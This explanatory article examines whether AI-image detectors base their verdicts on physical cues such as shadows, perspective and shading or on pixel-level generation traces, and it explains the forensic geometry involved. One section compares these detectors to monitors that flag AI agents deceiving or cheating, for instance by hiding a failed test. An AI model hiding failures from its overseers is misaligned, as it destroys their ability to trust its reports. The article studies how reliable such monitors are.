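# Testing whether learned monitors rely on physical consistency or on surface texture

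## What is being tested, and why does it matter which evidence a detector uses?

An AI-generated image detector is a learned model that takes an image and labels it real or AI-generated. Most detectors return only the label or the score it is based on. Some newer ones also write a justification, which may include claims about physics, such as that the light comes from two directions at once or that a shadow points the wrong way.

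Suppose such a detector receives a generated picture of a bottle on a table. It correctly labels the picture AI-generated and adds "the shadows are inconsistent", which is also correct, because the bottle's shadow falls to the left and every other shadow falls to the right. Someone then corrects the bottle's shadow and changes nothing else. The detector still labels the picture AI-generated, so the label did not depend on the inconsistent shadow.

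This example raises three separate questions: whether the verdict was right, what property of the image caused it, and whether the stated basis, meaning the evidence cited in the detector's text, matches that cause. For the bottle, the verdict was right, but something other than the shadow caused it, so the stated basis did not match the cause. A benchmark that counts correct labels tests only the verdict. Finding the cause requires changing one property of the image, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the output changes. The check should cover the score as well as the label, because a bad shadow might add a little to a score that was already far past the threshold, leaving the label unchanged.

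*EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction in different terms. It defines an artifact as an observable trace that may indicate manipulation, and counts it as evidence only once someone has shown that it supports the detector's prediction. An explanation can therefore fail by citing a flaw that the image does not contain, or by citing a real flaw that played no part in the decision. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of multimodal language models as deepfake detectors, describes a model that flagged a distortion nobody could find in the picture. A careful reader can catch that error. The error in the bottle example is harder to catch because the bad shadow is really in the picture, so checking the explanation against the picture will seem to confirm it.

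There is reason to doubt sentences about shadows in particular. Zhang and colleagues give "inconsistent lighting" as their example of a generic claim, the kind of phrase a language model produces when its text depends less on the image and more on habitual wording. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) asked vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, whether a shadow was consistent. Every model scored between 49.7% and 52.7% on this yes-or-no question, about what guessing would give.

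### How a camera and a diffusion model each produce an image

Apart from lens distortion, straight lines in a scene stay straight in a photograph, so some physical rules can be checked by hand. For example, the forensics researcher Hany Farid explains in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections* that a point on an object, the matching point on its shadow and the light source all lie on one line. They also line up in the photograph. The photographer doesn't have to do anything to make the shadows follow this rule, because the same sun lit the whole scene.

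A chip in the camera turns the sensor's recording into a photo by removing noise, filling in the colors that each sensor element did not measure, correcting the white balance, adjusting tones and sharpening edges. These steps shape the fine statistics of the pixels, as does the sensor's own noise, part of which forms a fixed pattern specific to the individual camera.

A latent diffusion model produces pixels differently. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, after observing that most of the bits in a digital image describe details nobody can see. They first train two networks, which together form an autoencoder. The encoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent code, and the decoder turns such a code back into pixels. At a compression factor of eight along each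 side, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions.

The generative part works entirely on these codes. During training, the software adds random noise ε to the code of a real image, in an amount set by a step number t, and a network called the denoiser estimates the noise from the result, z_t. Training minimizes the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖²,

the squared difference between the noise and the network's estimate of it. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, applies the denoiser repeatedly (usually with a text prompt as a further input), and passes the finished code once through the decoder.

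That objective does not refer to a lamp, a floor or a camera position. Classic computer graphics starts from a model of the three-dimensional scene and its lighting, so its shadows are correct by construction. An AI generator instead learns the statistics of many real images, which is why Farid expects perspective errors. He also expects that larger generators may eventually learn to avoid them. The design therefore allows physical errors, but how often they still occur has to be measured.

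Some generation traces come from the decoder, which must expand a coarse grid into a fine one. This upsampling leaves regular marks in the image's frequency spectrum, as Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) describe in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*. Generated images also lack a camera's random sensor noise, and Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) argue in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that this is because the latent code is too small to store it. A decoder trained to minimize squared error then does best by outputting the average of all possible noise patterns, which is close to no noise. Denoising can also leave traces, and traces vary with the generator's design. For example, PixelDiT, a recent generator that Cozzolino and colleagues tested, has no autoencoder and runs the diffusion directly on pixels.

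Physical errors and generation traces come largely from different parts of the machinery, so either can occur without the other. An ordinary photograph passed through the encoder and decoder keeps its correct shadows but acquires the decoder's traces. A rendered scene has correct shadows but never passed through a camera. Phones now mix captured and generated content in everyday use. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) shows a license plate that an AI zoom function sharpened into the wrong characters, turning an R into an A and an M into an N. The car and the light on it were real, but a generative model had supplied some of the pixels.

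### Three kinds of detector, and how to score them

The oldest approach still in wide use trains a network specifically on the traces that generation leaves in an image. NPR, for example, uses the relationships between neighboring pixels, which upsampling disturbs. DIRE reconstructs an image with a diffusion model and measures the error, which is usually lower for generated images than for real ones.

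A frozen-feature detector starts from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data for many uses. The usual choices are CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, and DINOv3, which learned from images alone. The foundation model stays unchanged and converts each picture into a list of numbers, x. Training adjusts only a small classifier on top, typically a weighted sum, w·x + b, whose value decides the label. No one specifies which evidence the detector should use, and the numbers in x have no obvious meaning, so the detector's accuracy reveals little about what affects its output.

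Then there are vision-language models that explain themselves. One is AIGI-Holmes, which Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) built by training a language model on 65,000 images with written explanations. Shown a candle burning in a jar, it called the image fake and explained that a flame in a sealed jar would soon use up the oxygen. The explanation reads as though it were the route to the verdict, but the arithmetic is more complicated. The final score for "fake" adds up three numbers:

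The combined score adds the language model's own score, the score of a classifier built on CLIP, and 0.2 times the score of a classifier built on NPR's pixel traces.

The score for "real" has the same form. If the language model by itself favors "real" by one point and the CLIP classifier favors "fake" by two, the label is "fake" unless the pixel-trace classifier strongly favors "real". In a version of the system without its last training stage, adding the two classifiers' scores raised accuracy on unseen generators from 97.2% to 98.9%, so they must have changed the label for some images. The text attached to those images justifies a verdict that the language model would not have reached alone. The language model receives features from both image networks, so its text may reflect some of what they detect, but the design doesn't guarantee this. AIGI-Holmes warns that models trained on written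 explanations may copy the template without understanding the flaw.

Accuracy is the share of all images that a detector labels correctly. It overstates the performance of a detector that favors the more common label. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of real images labeled real and the share of generated images labeled AI-generated. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) tested the detector NPR on Chameleon, a collection of hard examples from the internet. NPR labeled 99.9% of the real images correctly but only 4.6% of the generated ones, for a balanced accuracy of 52.3%. On a test set with nine real images for every generated one, the same performance would yield an accuracy of about 90%.

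AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector's scores rank generated images above real ones, before any threshold turns the scores into labels. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A detector can rank images well and still mislabel many of them if its threshold is poorly chosen.

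Detectors that use frozen features have recently overtaken specialized detectors in balanced accuracy. *Simplicity Prevails* reports a mean of 94.0% for a linear classifier on DINOv3 across four collections of images from the open internet, against 85.0% for the best specialized detector it tested. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Cai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.5% on a similar range of images with another frozen model, using that model's encodings of the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo" as the classifier's starting weights. These results are impressive, but they don't show what evidence the detectors rely on.

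The fake rate, which is the share of images in a given condition that a detector labels AI-generated, correctly or not, is more useful there. Comparing the rate across two conditions that differ in one respect shows how much that difference affects the detector's labels. Nebioglu and colleagues ran real photographs through an autoencoder without adding any generated content, and the fake rate for one trace-trained detector rose from 0.01 to 0.91.

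### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the evidence the task is meant to test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularized the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, which collects examples from across machine learning. In their own toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned position and ignored shape.

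In the toy example, a rule based on shape, a rule based on position and a rule that counts white pixels all score the same as long as the test images resemble the training images. Testing on more such images won't distinguish them. The same paper describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had been identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the proportion of patients with the disease differs between hospitals.

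Image detectors can also rely on shortcuts. Researchers first reported that the detector DIRE was robust. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection*, a review by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), says later work found that DIRE relied heavily on file compression, because the real images in its data were JPEGs and the generated ones were PNGs.

File format is plainly a shortcut in this sense, but whether a generation trace counts as one depends on the task. If the task is to say whether a generator made the image, a mark left by the generator is about as direct as evidence gets, and a detector can legitimately use it. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The trace becomes a shortcut once someone claims, or the detector's own text says, that the verdict is based on the physics of the scene.

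Even someone who only wants correct labels has reason to care which evidence a detector uses, because that evidence determines when the detector will fail. Compression damages fine pixel statistics but leaves shadows where they are. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, NPR's macro-F1, a score that penalizes both missed fakes and false alarms, dropped from 93.8% to 41.2% after strong JPEG compression, which images routinely undergo online. A detector that measured shadows would have lost much less, but it could not judge a picture taken under an overcast sky, and it would get worse as generators improved at geometry. A user who wrongly believes that a detector relies on shadows will therefore expect the wrong failures. This matters even more in court or in a newsroom because, as Zhang and colleagues argue, a wrong verdict with a convincing explanation is harder to catch than one with no explanation.

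### Why image forensics may be informative about other monitors

AI developers also use learned models, called misbehavior monitors, to flag deception, cheating or other unwanted conduct by their systems. A monitor may give a reason for its alarm, for example that a coding agent hid a failed test. The same three questions apply: whether the alarm is right, what in the record caused it, and whether the stated reason names that cause.

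These questions are harder to answer for monitors of AI agents than for image detectors. Whether an agent meant to deceive is often a matter of judgment, and the person judging may have little evidence beyond the record the monitor was given. In an image, anyone can check a shadow with a ruler, without consulting the detector, and an experimenter can correct the shadow and know what the right answer is afterward. That makes image forensics convenient for testing whether a learned model uses the relevant evidence when an easier signal is also available, and whether its explanations reveal when it has used the easier signal instead.

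The analogy to misbehavior monitors may fail. A written record doesn't come from a decoder, so it may contain nothing like a generation trace. Or it may contain a textual equivalent, such as phrases that happened to be common in the examples of misconduct the monitor learned from.

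## How do light, shadows and vanishing points expose an inconsistent image?

Three physical cues are simple enough to check by hand: vanishing points, the positions of cast shadows, and the direction of the light as the shading on an object reveals it. The calculations for vanishing points and shadows both rest on the way a camera projects a scene. Put the camera at the origin of a coordinate system, with Z measuring distance in front of it. A point at (X, Y, Z) then appears in the image at

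(fX/Z, fY/Z),

where f is the focal length, as Farid explains in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022). Division by Z makes distant objects look small. Because it keeps straight lines straight, an analyst can do both checks by drawing on the flat picture, without knowing how far away anything was.

### Vanishing points

Railway tracks seem to converge as they recede, and the projection formula explains why. Take a line that starts at (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and runs in the direction (u, v, w). After t steps it has reached (X₀ + tu, Y₀ + tv, Z₀ + tw), which the camera puts at

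(f(X₀ + tu)/(Z₀ + tw), f(Y₀ + tv)/(Z₀ + tw)).

As t grows, the image position approaches (fu/w, fv/w). This limit depends only on the line's direction, so all lines with the same direction converge on the same image point, called their vanishing point, however far apart they are in the scene. The vanishing point often lies outside the frame. If w is zero, the lines are parallel to the sensor, so they stay parallel in the image and their vanishing point is at infinity.

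Parallel lines in a scene share a vanishing point in the image, even when they belong to separate objects. If the edge of a kitchen counter runs parallel to the joints between the floor tiles, it must share their vanishing point, although the counter is about a meter higher. A table standing at an angle to the tiles has its own vanishing points, but those of its horizontal edges must fall on the same straight line in the image as the vanishing points of all other horizontal lines. This line is called the vanishing line. The rule also applies to mirrors, because the lines that join objects to their reflections are all perpendicular to the glass and therefore parallel to one another.

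The test needs at least three lines in the image that the analyst has good reason to think are parallel in the scene. Two are not enough, because any two lines cross somewhere unless they are parallel in the picture. The arithmetic is easiest in homogeneous coordinates, which write an image point (x, y) as the triple (x, y, 1) and a line ax + by + c = 0 as the triple (a, b, c). The line through two points p and q is then their cross product, p × q, and the crossing point of two lines is the cross product of the lines:

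(a₁, b₁, c₁) × (a₂, b₂, c₂) = (b₁c₂ − c₁b₂, c₁a₂ − a₁c₂, a₁b₂ − b₁a₂).

Dividing the first two numbers of the result by the last one gives ordinary coordinates again. If the last number is zero, the lines are parallel in the image.

Suppose two tile joints lie along y = 0.5x and y = −0.25x + 3. As triples, they are (0.5, −1, 0) and (−0.25, −1, 3). Their cross product is (−3, −1.5, −0.75), and dividing by −0.75 gives the point where they meet, (4, 2). Another joint along y = 0.25x + 1 also passes through this point. A counter edge along y = 0.4x + 1 has y = 2.6 at x = 4, so it passes 0.6 above the point. If one unit is 100 pixels, the edge misses by 60 pixels, far more than a careful person would be off when marking a sharp edge.

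With more than two lines, small marking errors mean that the lines never cross at exactly one point. Farid therefore looks for the point v with the smallest total squared distance to all of them,

E(v) = Σᵢ (nᵢ · (v − pᵢ))²,

where pᵢ is a point on line i and nᵢ is a unit vector perpendicular to it. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = (Σ nᵢnᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ nᵢnᵢᵀpᵢ. The output is a best point plus a distance from each line to it. Small distances are compatible with imprecise marking, and large ones probably mean that something is physically wrong.

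The distances do not always reveal which line is inconsistent, though. For the first two tile joints and the counter edge, the best-fitting point is about (3.64, 2.13), and the lines miss it by 0.27, 0.04 and 0.31 respectively, so one genuine joint is nearly as far off as the counter edge. Three lines can reveal an inconsistency, but identifying the line responsible takes more lines from the same floor.

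The test is sensitive to small errors when the lines are nearly parallel in the picture. The lines y = 0.5x and y = 0.48x + 1 meet at x = 50. Lowering the second slope to 0.47, a turn of less than half a degree, moves the crossing to about x = 33. An equal change of slope in the tile example moves the crossing by only about 0.06. Cheap lenses also bend straight edges, and the analyst has to correct this before applying the test. The analyst must also judge whether the lines were parallel in the scene, because no calculation can confirm that, for example, a photographed cupboard was built square.

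American Scientist's *How to Detect Faked Photos* (2017) describes a stricter check for pictures with three sets of parallel lines at right angles to one another, such as the edges of a box. The three vanishing points form a triangle whose altitudes cross where the camera's optical axis meets the sensor. In an uncropped photograph, that point should be near the center. An innocent crop moves it, so this check requires some knowledge of the file's history.

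### Cast shadows

A shadow point, the matching object point and the light source lie on one line because the object blocks the straight path from the light to the shadow. Farid points out in *Photo Forensics* (2015) that this holds whatever surface the shadow falls on. In his street scene, part of a sign's shadow falls on a building, and a line from a point in that part of the shadow through the matching point on the sign still runs to the sun.

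The shadow test uses pairs of matching points, one on a shadow and one on the object that cast it. Each pair defines a line, and if one source lit the scene, all the lines must cross at the image position of that source. The computation is the same as in the tile example. If the lines there had come from shadows, (4, 2) would be the position of the light, and the object on the line y = 0.4x + 1 would have the wrong shadow. The sun's rays are practically parallel, so in sunlight the lines cross at the rays' vanishing point, which is where the sun appears in the image.

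If the light is behind the camera, its Z is negative, so the projection formula flips it to the opposite side of the image. A sun high behind the photographer gets a position low in the picture or below it, where the camera's shadow would fall. A light position below the frame is therefore not a sign of forgery. The shadow also now lies between the object and the crossing point on each line. If the light is directly above or below the camera, the lines are parallel in the image. An analyst has to try all of these possibilities before calling the shadows inconsistent.

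Farid pasted a car into his street scene to demonstrate the method. He writes that few people would notice anything wrong, but the lines from the car's shadow missed the point where all the others met. The same analysis exposed a viral video from 2012 in which an eagle appeared to snatch a child from a park lawn. According to American Scientist, the eagle and the child were computer graphics added to real footage, and their shadows did not match the rest of the park.

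A point in a shadow is easy to match to the exact point that cast it when that point is the tip of a cone, but hard to match for almost any other object, such as a bush with a ragged shadow. In *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows*, Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013) therefore replaced each line with a wedge. The analyst picks a point in the shadow and draws two lines from it that comfortably enclose every part of the object that might have cast it. The light must lie inside this wedge, which extends indefinitely beyond the object.

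An analyst can also use attached shadows, which form where an object blocks its own light, such as in a fold in a shirt. The analyst marks the boundary between the bright and dark sides. Each boundary limits the light only to a half-plane, everything on the bright side of a line, but clothing provides many such boundaries.

Each edge of a wedge, and each half-plane, becomes one linear inequality for the unknown light position q:

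n · (q − p) ≥ 0,

where p is a point on the edge and n is perpendicular to it, pointing toward the permitted side. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear inequalities, then determines whether any q satisfies them all. To handle conflicts, Kee and colleagues give every inequality a slack sᵢ, the amount by which the solution may violate it, and

minimize s₁ + s₂ + … + s_m, subject to nᵢ · (q − pᵢ) ≥ −sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0.

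If the smallest total slack is zero, some light position is consistent with every shadow. The program runs a second time with all the wedges and half-planes reversed, to cover a light behind the camera. The shadows count as inconsistent only if the smallest total is above zero in both runs.

Suppose a post's shadow has a point at (0, 0), and its wedge requires the light's position (x, y) to satisfy 0.5x ≤ y ≤ 2x. A chair's shadow has a point at (6, 0), and its wedge requires x + y ≥ 6 and 3x + y ≤ 18. A light at (4, 4) satisfies both wedges. A pasted-in ball has a shadow point at (2, 0), and its wedge requires x + y ≤ 2 and x + 2y ≥ 2. No light position can satisfy all three wedges, because x + y cannot be both at least 6 and at most 2. The smallest total slack is 4, for instance at (2, 2), which misses the chair's and ball's wedges by 2 each. Reversing the wedges also leaves no valid position,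 since the post would then require x ≤ 0 and the chair x ≥ 6.

Any two of these three objects could share a light. The ball and the chair, for example, could share one behind the camera at (8, −4). No position works for all three, but the calculation doesn't show that the ball is the one that was added. Kee and colleagues search for the smallest group of constraints that cannot all hold and show that group to the analyst. If a dozen other shadows in the scene agree with the post and the chair, the ball is probably the added object.

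Single wedges are weak evidence. The researchers rendered a scene of seven objects under 147 light positions and calculated how often a randomly placed light would satisfy a given number of constraints by luck. The median probability was 0.73 for one constraint, 0.25 for three, 0.10 for five and 0.01 for twenty. They then built about a million composites in which some of the objects had different lighting from the rest. The number of constraints largely decided how small a mismatch the method could catch:

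| Shadow constraints | Difference in light direction at which detection reached 80% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100° |
| 20 | 35° |
| 50 | 10° |

The method never flagged a consistent version of the scene. These results come from one computer-generated scene with point lights, so they show what the geometry permits more than how well an analyst would do with a blurry news photo. A little evidence on analysts comes from five people with some photo-editing experience, who got an hour of training and then analyzed a photograph of toys into which the researchers had inserted a dinosaur. All five completed the analysis successfully, in 30 minutes on average, though one used an invalid constraint.

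### Light direction from shading

The third cue, the direction of the light, can be checked without a shadow on the ground. In *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting inconsistencies in lighting*, Johnson and Farid (2005) consider composites such as two people standing side by side who were originally photographed under different lighting. Their method estimates a light direction for each person so that an analyst can compare the two.

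They start from a model of matte surfaces. A perfectly matte surface scatters light equally in all directions, so its brightness depends on how directly it faces the light and not on where the camera is. If N is the surface normal, a unit vector pointing straight out of the surface, and L is a vector pointing toward the light, the brightness is

I = N · L + A,

where A is a constant for ambient light arriving from all around. (A full version multiplies N · L by the surface's reflectance, but only the direction of L matters here, so the method sets the reflectance to one.)

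A single photograph rarely reveals which way a surface faces in three dimensions. Johnson and Farid's solution was to use only the object's outline. That is where the surface turns out of sight, so its normal has no component toward the camera and lies flat in the image. Anyone can read it off by drawing a perpendicular to the outline. As Farid, in *A Survey of Image Forgery Detection*, sets out the calculation, each outline point then gives one equation,

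Nₓ Lₓ + N_y L_y + A = I,

with three unknowns: Lₓ, L_y and A. Three points with different normals suffice. With more, the equations form a system Mv = b, in which each row of M holds (Nₓ, N_y, 1) for one point, v holds the unknowns and b the measured intensities. The least-squares solution, which minimizes the sum of squared errors, is v = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀb.

Take three outline points whose normals lie at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, measured counterclockwise from the right, with intensities of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.50. The equations are

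Lₓ + A = 0.80
0.707 Lₓ + 0.707 L_y + A = 0.84
L_y + A = 0.50.

Substituting Lₓ = 0.80 − A and L_y = 0.50 − A into the middle equation gives A ≈ 0.19, so Lₓ ≈ 0.61 and L_y ≈ 0.31. The light's angle is the arctangent of 0.31/0.61, or about 27 degrees, which places the light to the right and somewhat above. The method gives only the light's direction within the image, not whether the light was in front of the person or behind.

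The estimate is more sensitive to measurement error when the normals are close together. In this example, misreading the middle intensity by 0.01 shifts the estimate by about one degree. If the normals had been at 0, 10 and 20 degrees under the same light, the same misreading would have moved the estimate from 27 degrees to about 101. A person whose arms and shoulders are partly hidden may not show enough outline for a usable estimate.

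*Handling Multiple Materials for Exposure of Digital Forgeries using 2-D Lighting Environments* (Riess, Unberath and colleagues, 2016) lists further obstacles. Hair and patterned clothes do not fit the model, folds cast small shadows, and all the outline points have to come from the same material. In one example, light fell on a man in a black T-shirt from the upper right, but the calculation treated the dark shirt as a poorly lit surface and put the source at the lower right, at −61.5 degrees. The paper's remedy uses places where two materials face the same way. Both should be equally bright there, so any difference must come from the materials, and the software can rescale one to match the other. This cut the median error by almost half.

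Nearby lamps are another source of error, since the model assumes that all light arrives from the same direction. Riess and colleagues calculated that their indoor lamps, about 1.5 meters from the subject, could shift individual readings by up to 9.4 degrees. A difference of a few degrees between two people in a room is therefore not evidence of splicing. Their example of a spliced picture had estimates of 46.8 and 4.6 degrees, a gap much harder to explain by lamp distance.

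Later methods drop the assumption of a single light and describe the whole lighting environment as a weighted sum of nine basic patterns. Farid explains that an analyst can use normals along an outline to recover five numbers that capture part of this description. Recovering all nine weights requires a three-dimensional model of the object. Fitting such models can be slow and may need manual work, as Farid notes in *Photo forensics from lighting environments*, so the approach does not suit checking images in bulk. Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2014), in *Exposing Photo Manipulation From Shading and Shadows*, instead combined shading and shadow constraints in one linear program for a distant light.

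### What a passed or failed test proves

A failed test shows that the image does not fit the test's assumptions, which can happen even when the image is authentic. For example, a shadow test may assume a single light when the room contains two lamps. Kee and colleagues consider this a manageable risk because several lights usually give each object several visible shadows. An analyst may also have matched a shadow to the wrong object, or missed the curve that a wide-angle lens put into a wall. Someone else can check the analyst's work for such errors, and Kee and colleagues see this as the main strength of their method. People can argue about whether the analyst drew the wedges in the right places instead of whether the lighting looks right. Even when a failed test correctly identifies an inconsistent image, it doesn't show whether a person with editing software or an image generator made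 the mistake.

Passing the test proves less than failing it, because the rules are necessary conditions for authenticity that a fake can also satisfy. Kee and colleagues made such a fake by sliding a toy robot's shadow along the rays from the light. The shadow was distorted, but every line from it still led to the true light position, so the image passed. In another picture, they rotated an apple and left its old shadow in place. That image also passed, because the apple's wedge was wide enough to include the real light. Images made with conventional computer graphics would also pass.

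Passing the test is stronger evidence when the image could more easily have failed. With three constraints, a light in a random position has about a one in four chance of fitting, so a pass is weak evidence. With twenty, the chance is about one in a hundred. Kee and colleagues applied their method to a famous photograph from the 1969 moon landing, whose shadows conspiracy theorists had called impossible, and found a region of light positions that satisfied every constraint. This refutes the claim that the shadows are impossible, but a photograph taken in a studio with one strong lamp could have passed the same test.

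### How well people see these errors

People are bad at noticing such inconsistencies. In *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes* (Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha, 2001), volunteers looked for a cube lit differently from the others. When all the cubes had the same orientation, volunteers were right about 90% of the time after a 120-millisecond glance. When the cubes had random orientations, so that viewers could no longer spot the odd one by its pattern of light and dark faces, accuracy averaged 65% at best, where guessing would give 50%.

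Inconsistent lighting was no easier to spot in real scenes. The researchers edited photographs so that the light on different parts of the scene disagreed by an average of 90 degrees, and showed each one alongside an unedited photograph. Volunteers who knew what to look for did not do significantly better than chance when they saw each picture for one second. With five seconds, they chose correctly 70% of the time. That figure may overstate how well they detected the inconsistent light, because the editing could have left visible edges or color differences that gave the altered picture away. Other volunteers, told only to pick the doctored picture, performed at chance even with five seconds.

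Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that the visual system estimates the light direction separately for each object and never compares the estimates across the scene. They suggest it evolved this way because the estimates always agreed under a single sun, so comparing them had no benefit.

People also struggle to spot inconsistent cast shadows. In *Can People Detect Errors in Shadows and Reflections?*, Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) rendered city scenes in which one lamppost had either the correct shadow or one from a different sun position. The researchers pointed out the lamppost, told participants that a single source lit the scene, and set no time limit. Participants judged 61% of the scenes correctly, recognizing 75% of the correct shadows but only 46% of the wrong ones.

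When people could rotate the shadow themselves, they put it within 10 degrees of the right position only about half the time. That task may have been too easy, because a shadow rotated on the flat image has the wrong shape as well as the wrong direction. The researchers therefore rendered new versions in which every shadow was physically possible for some sun position, and let people scroll through eleven of them. People chose the correct version 25% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing, and 55% of their choices were correct or one step away. Larger errors were somewhat easier to see. People had similar trouble with reflections, which obey the vanishing-point rule.

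*Can People Identify Original and Manipulated Photos of Real-World Scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) compared physically impossible edits, such as shadows that imply two suns, with plausible ones, such as whiter teeth. More than 1,300 people took part in two experiments, and those in the first classified about 60% of the photos correctly, as Axios reported in *We aren't very good at spotting fake photos* (2017). The impossible edits were easier to detect in one experiment and harder in the other. People who correctly identified a photo as manipulated often could not locate the manipulation.

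Given these results, when a detector's written reason mentions a shadow, a person's impression that the shadow looks right or wrong is weak evidence for or against that reason. The geometric calculation is a better test. Kee and colleagues report that theirs worked well on simple computer-generated scenes from an earlier study by Farid and Mary Bravo, in which people did poorly at judging whether two sets of shadows were consistent.

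## Do generated images still break the physical rules?

A detector can use wrong shadows as evidence only if generators still produce them. In 2022, the leading generator did so in nearly every scene measured. The shadow error rate of current generators is much less certain because most recent studies measure something narrower.

### DALL-E 2 in 2022

Farid applied the vanishing-point and shadow tests to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's text-to-image generator at the time, with prompts chosen to yield measurable geometry. He generated 25 pictures of a kitchen with a tiled floor. The joints between the tiles met at a common vanishing point to within a few pixels, but the edges of the countertop had a different vanishing point in all 25 pictures. A counter standing at an angle to the tiles would not explain this, because its vanishing point would still lie on the floor's vanishing line, and it did not.

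Another 25 pictures showed three cubes on a sunny sidewalk. The shadows looked plausible, and asking for a cloudy day correctly removed them. But the lines from the shadows through the cubes did not meet at a single light position in any of the sunny pictures. Mirrors were worse, with 22 of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and its reflection obviously wrong. Farid measured two that looked plausible, and they were wrong too. He concluded that DALL-E 2's perspective and shadows were generally consistent locally but not across the whole scene.

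*Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022) examined the shading on objects by comparing 50 generated pictures of a concrete garden sphere with 50 photographs of such spheres. The surface normal at every point of a sphere follows from its outline, so Farid could recover all nine weights of the lighting environment. After he divided out overall brightness, the median weights of the two sets agreed fairly well, with an R² of 0.80 (1 would mean that one set predicts the other perfectly). The main difference was that the generated spheres tended to be lit from the front and back at once, which is rare in photographs.

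Farid then generated ten gardens with several spheres each and compared the lighting on every pair of spheres within a picture. R² was only 0.54 to 0.69, depending on the type of weight, and he concluded that lighting varied more within a picture than it should. The gap from 0.80 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 0.80 comes from medians over 50 images, which average out measurement noise, while the lower values come from individual spheres. He also had no photographs of gardens with several spheres to show how closely the lighting estimates match when the lighting is consistent.

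The perspective results depend less on such a baseline, because geometry determines in advance what a correct picture looks like. The floor tiles also follow the rules of perspective, which shows that Farid marked his lines accurately.

### Classifiers that receive only geometry

Farid drew his lines by hand on a few dozen pictures, whereas Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, automated the search for geometric differences and ran it on hundreds of thousands. They used 400,000 real photographs of rooms and 125,000 of streets and landscapes. A captioning model described each photograph, and the image generator Kandinsky 3 made a picture from each description, so the real and generated sets had similar subjects.

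To exclude images that are easy to classify from their pixels, the researchers first trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, to tell real images from generated ones. On indoor scenes it reached an AUC of 0.99. They then collected the test images that this "prequalifier" classified with low confidence and, separately, those it misclassified. For indoor scenes, the low-confidence group had 23,213 real and 13,840 generated images, and the misclassified group had 10,399 real and 5,756 generated images.

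Next they trained three classifiers that never receive the image. Each gets the output of another pretrained network, which serves as an extractor:

- One gets a perspective field, which records for each pixel which way is up and how far the line of sight tilts above or below the horizon.
- Another gets a list of the straight line segments in the image.
- The last gets black-and-white masks that mark objects and their shadows.

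On the images where the prequalifier performed at chance, the best of these classifiers reached AUCs of 0.82 indoors (line segments) and 0.84 outdoors (perspective fields). On the images the prequalifier misclassified, where its AUC was 0 by construction, they reached up to 0.82. This second result is the paper's best evidence that the geometric classifiers did not rely on the same pixel signal as the prequalifier. If they had, that signal would have misled them too, and their AUC would have fallen below 0.5.

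The supplement to *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* also tests other generators, with captions from recent photographs to rule out differences in the age of the images. The table gives AUCs for indoor and outdoor scenes together. All the classifiers were trained only on Kandinsky images.

| What the classifier receives | Kandinsky, full test set | Stable Diffusion XL | PixArt-α | DeepFloyd IF |
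|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and shadow masks | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Perspective field | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Line segments | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Pixels (the prequalifier) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The classifiers transfer to two of the three unfamiliar generators but barely beat chance on the third, DeepFloyd. Sarkar and colleagues could detect DeepFloyd images reliably after training on them, so those images differ from photographs in ways the original classifiers had not learned.

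### Does hiding the pixels leave only geometry?

Sarkar and colleagues conclude that generators cannot reliably reproduce the geometry of real scenes. Their experiment directly supports a weaker claim, that the extractors' outputs differ between real and generated images. None of the three classifiers computes a vanishing point or a light position. Each learned from the labels "real" and "generated", so it could use any difference in the extractor's output, whether or not that difference comes from a broken physical rule.

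Some of those differences can arise without any error in perspective. If a generator produces a larger share of eye-level views than photographers do, its perspective fields will differ from those of photographs even if every line converges correctly. The supplement's histograms do show that the average tilt of the view differs between the two sets. Other differences may come from fine texture. A line detector works on edges, so it may split a soft or slightly wavy window frame into several short segments but detect a crisp one as a single long segment. The list of segments would then carry information about texture as well as geometry.

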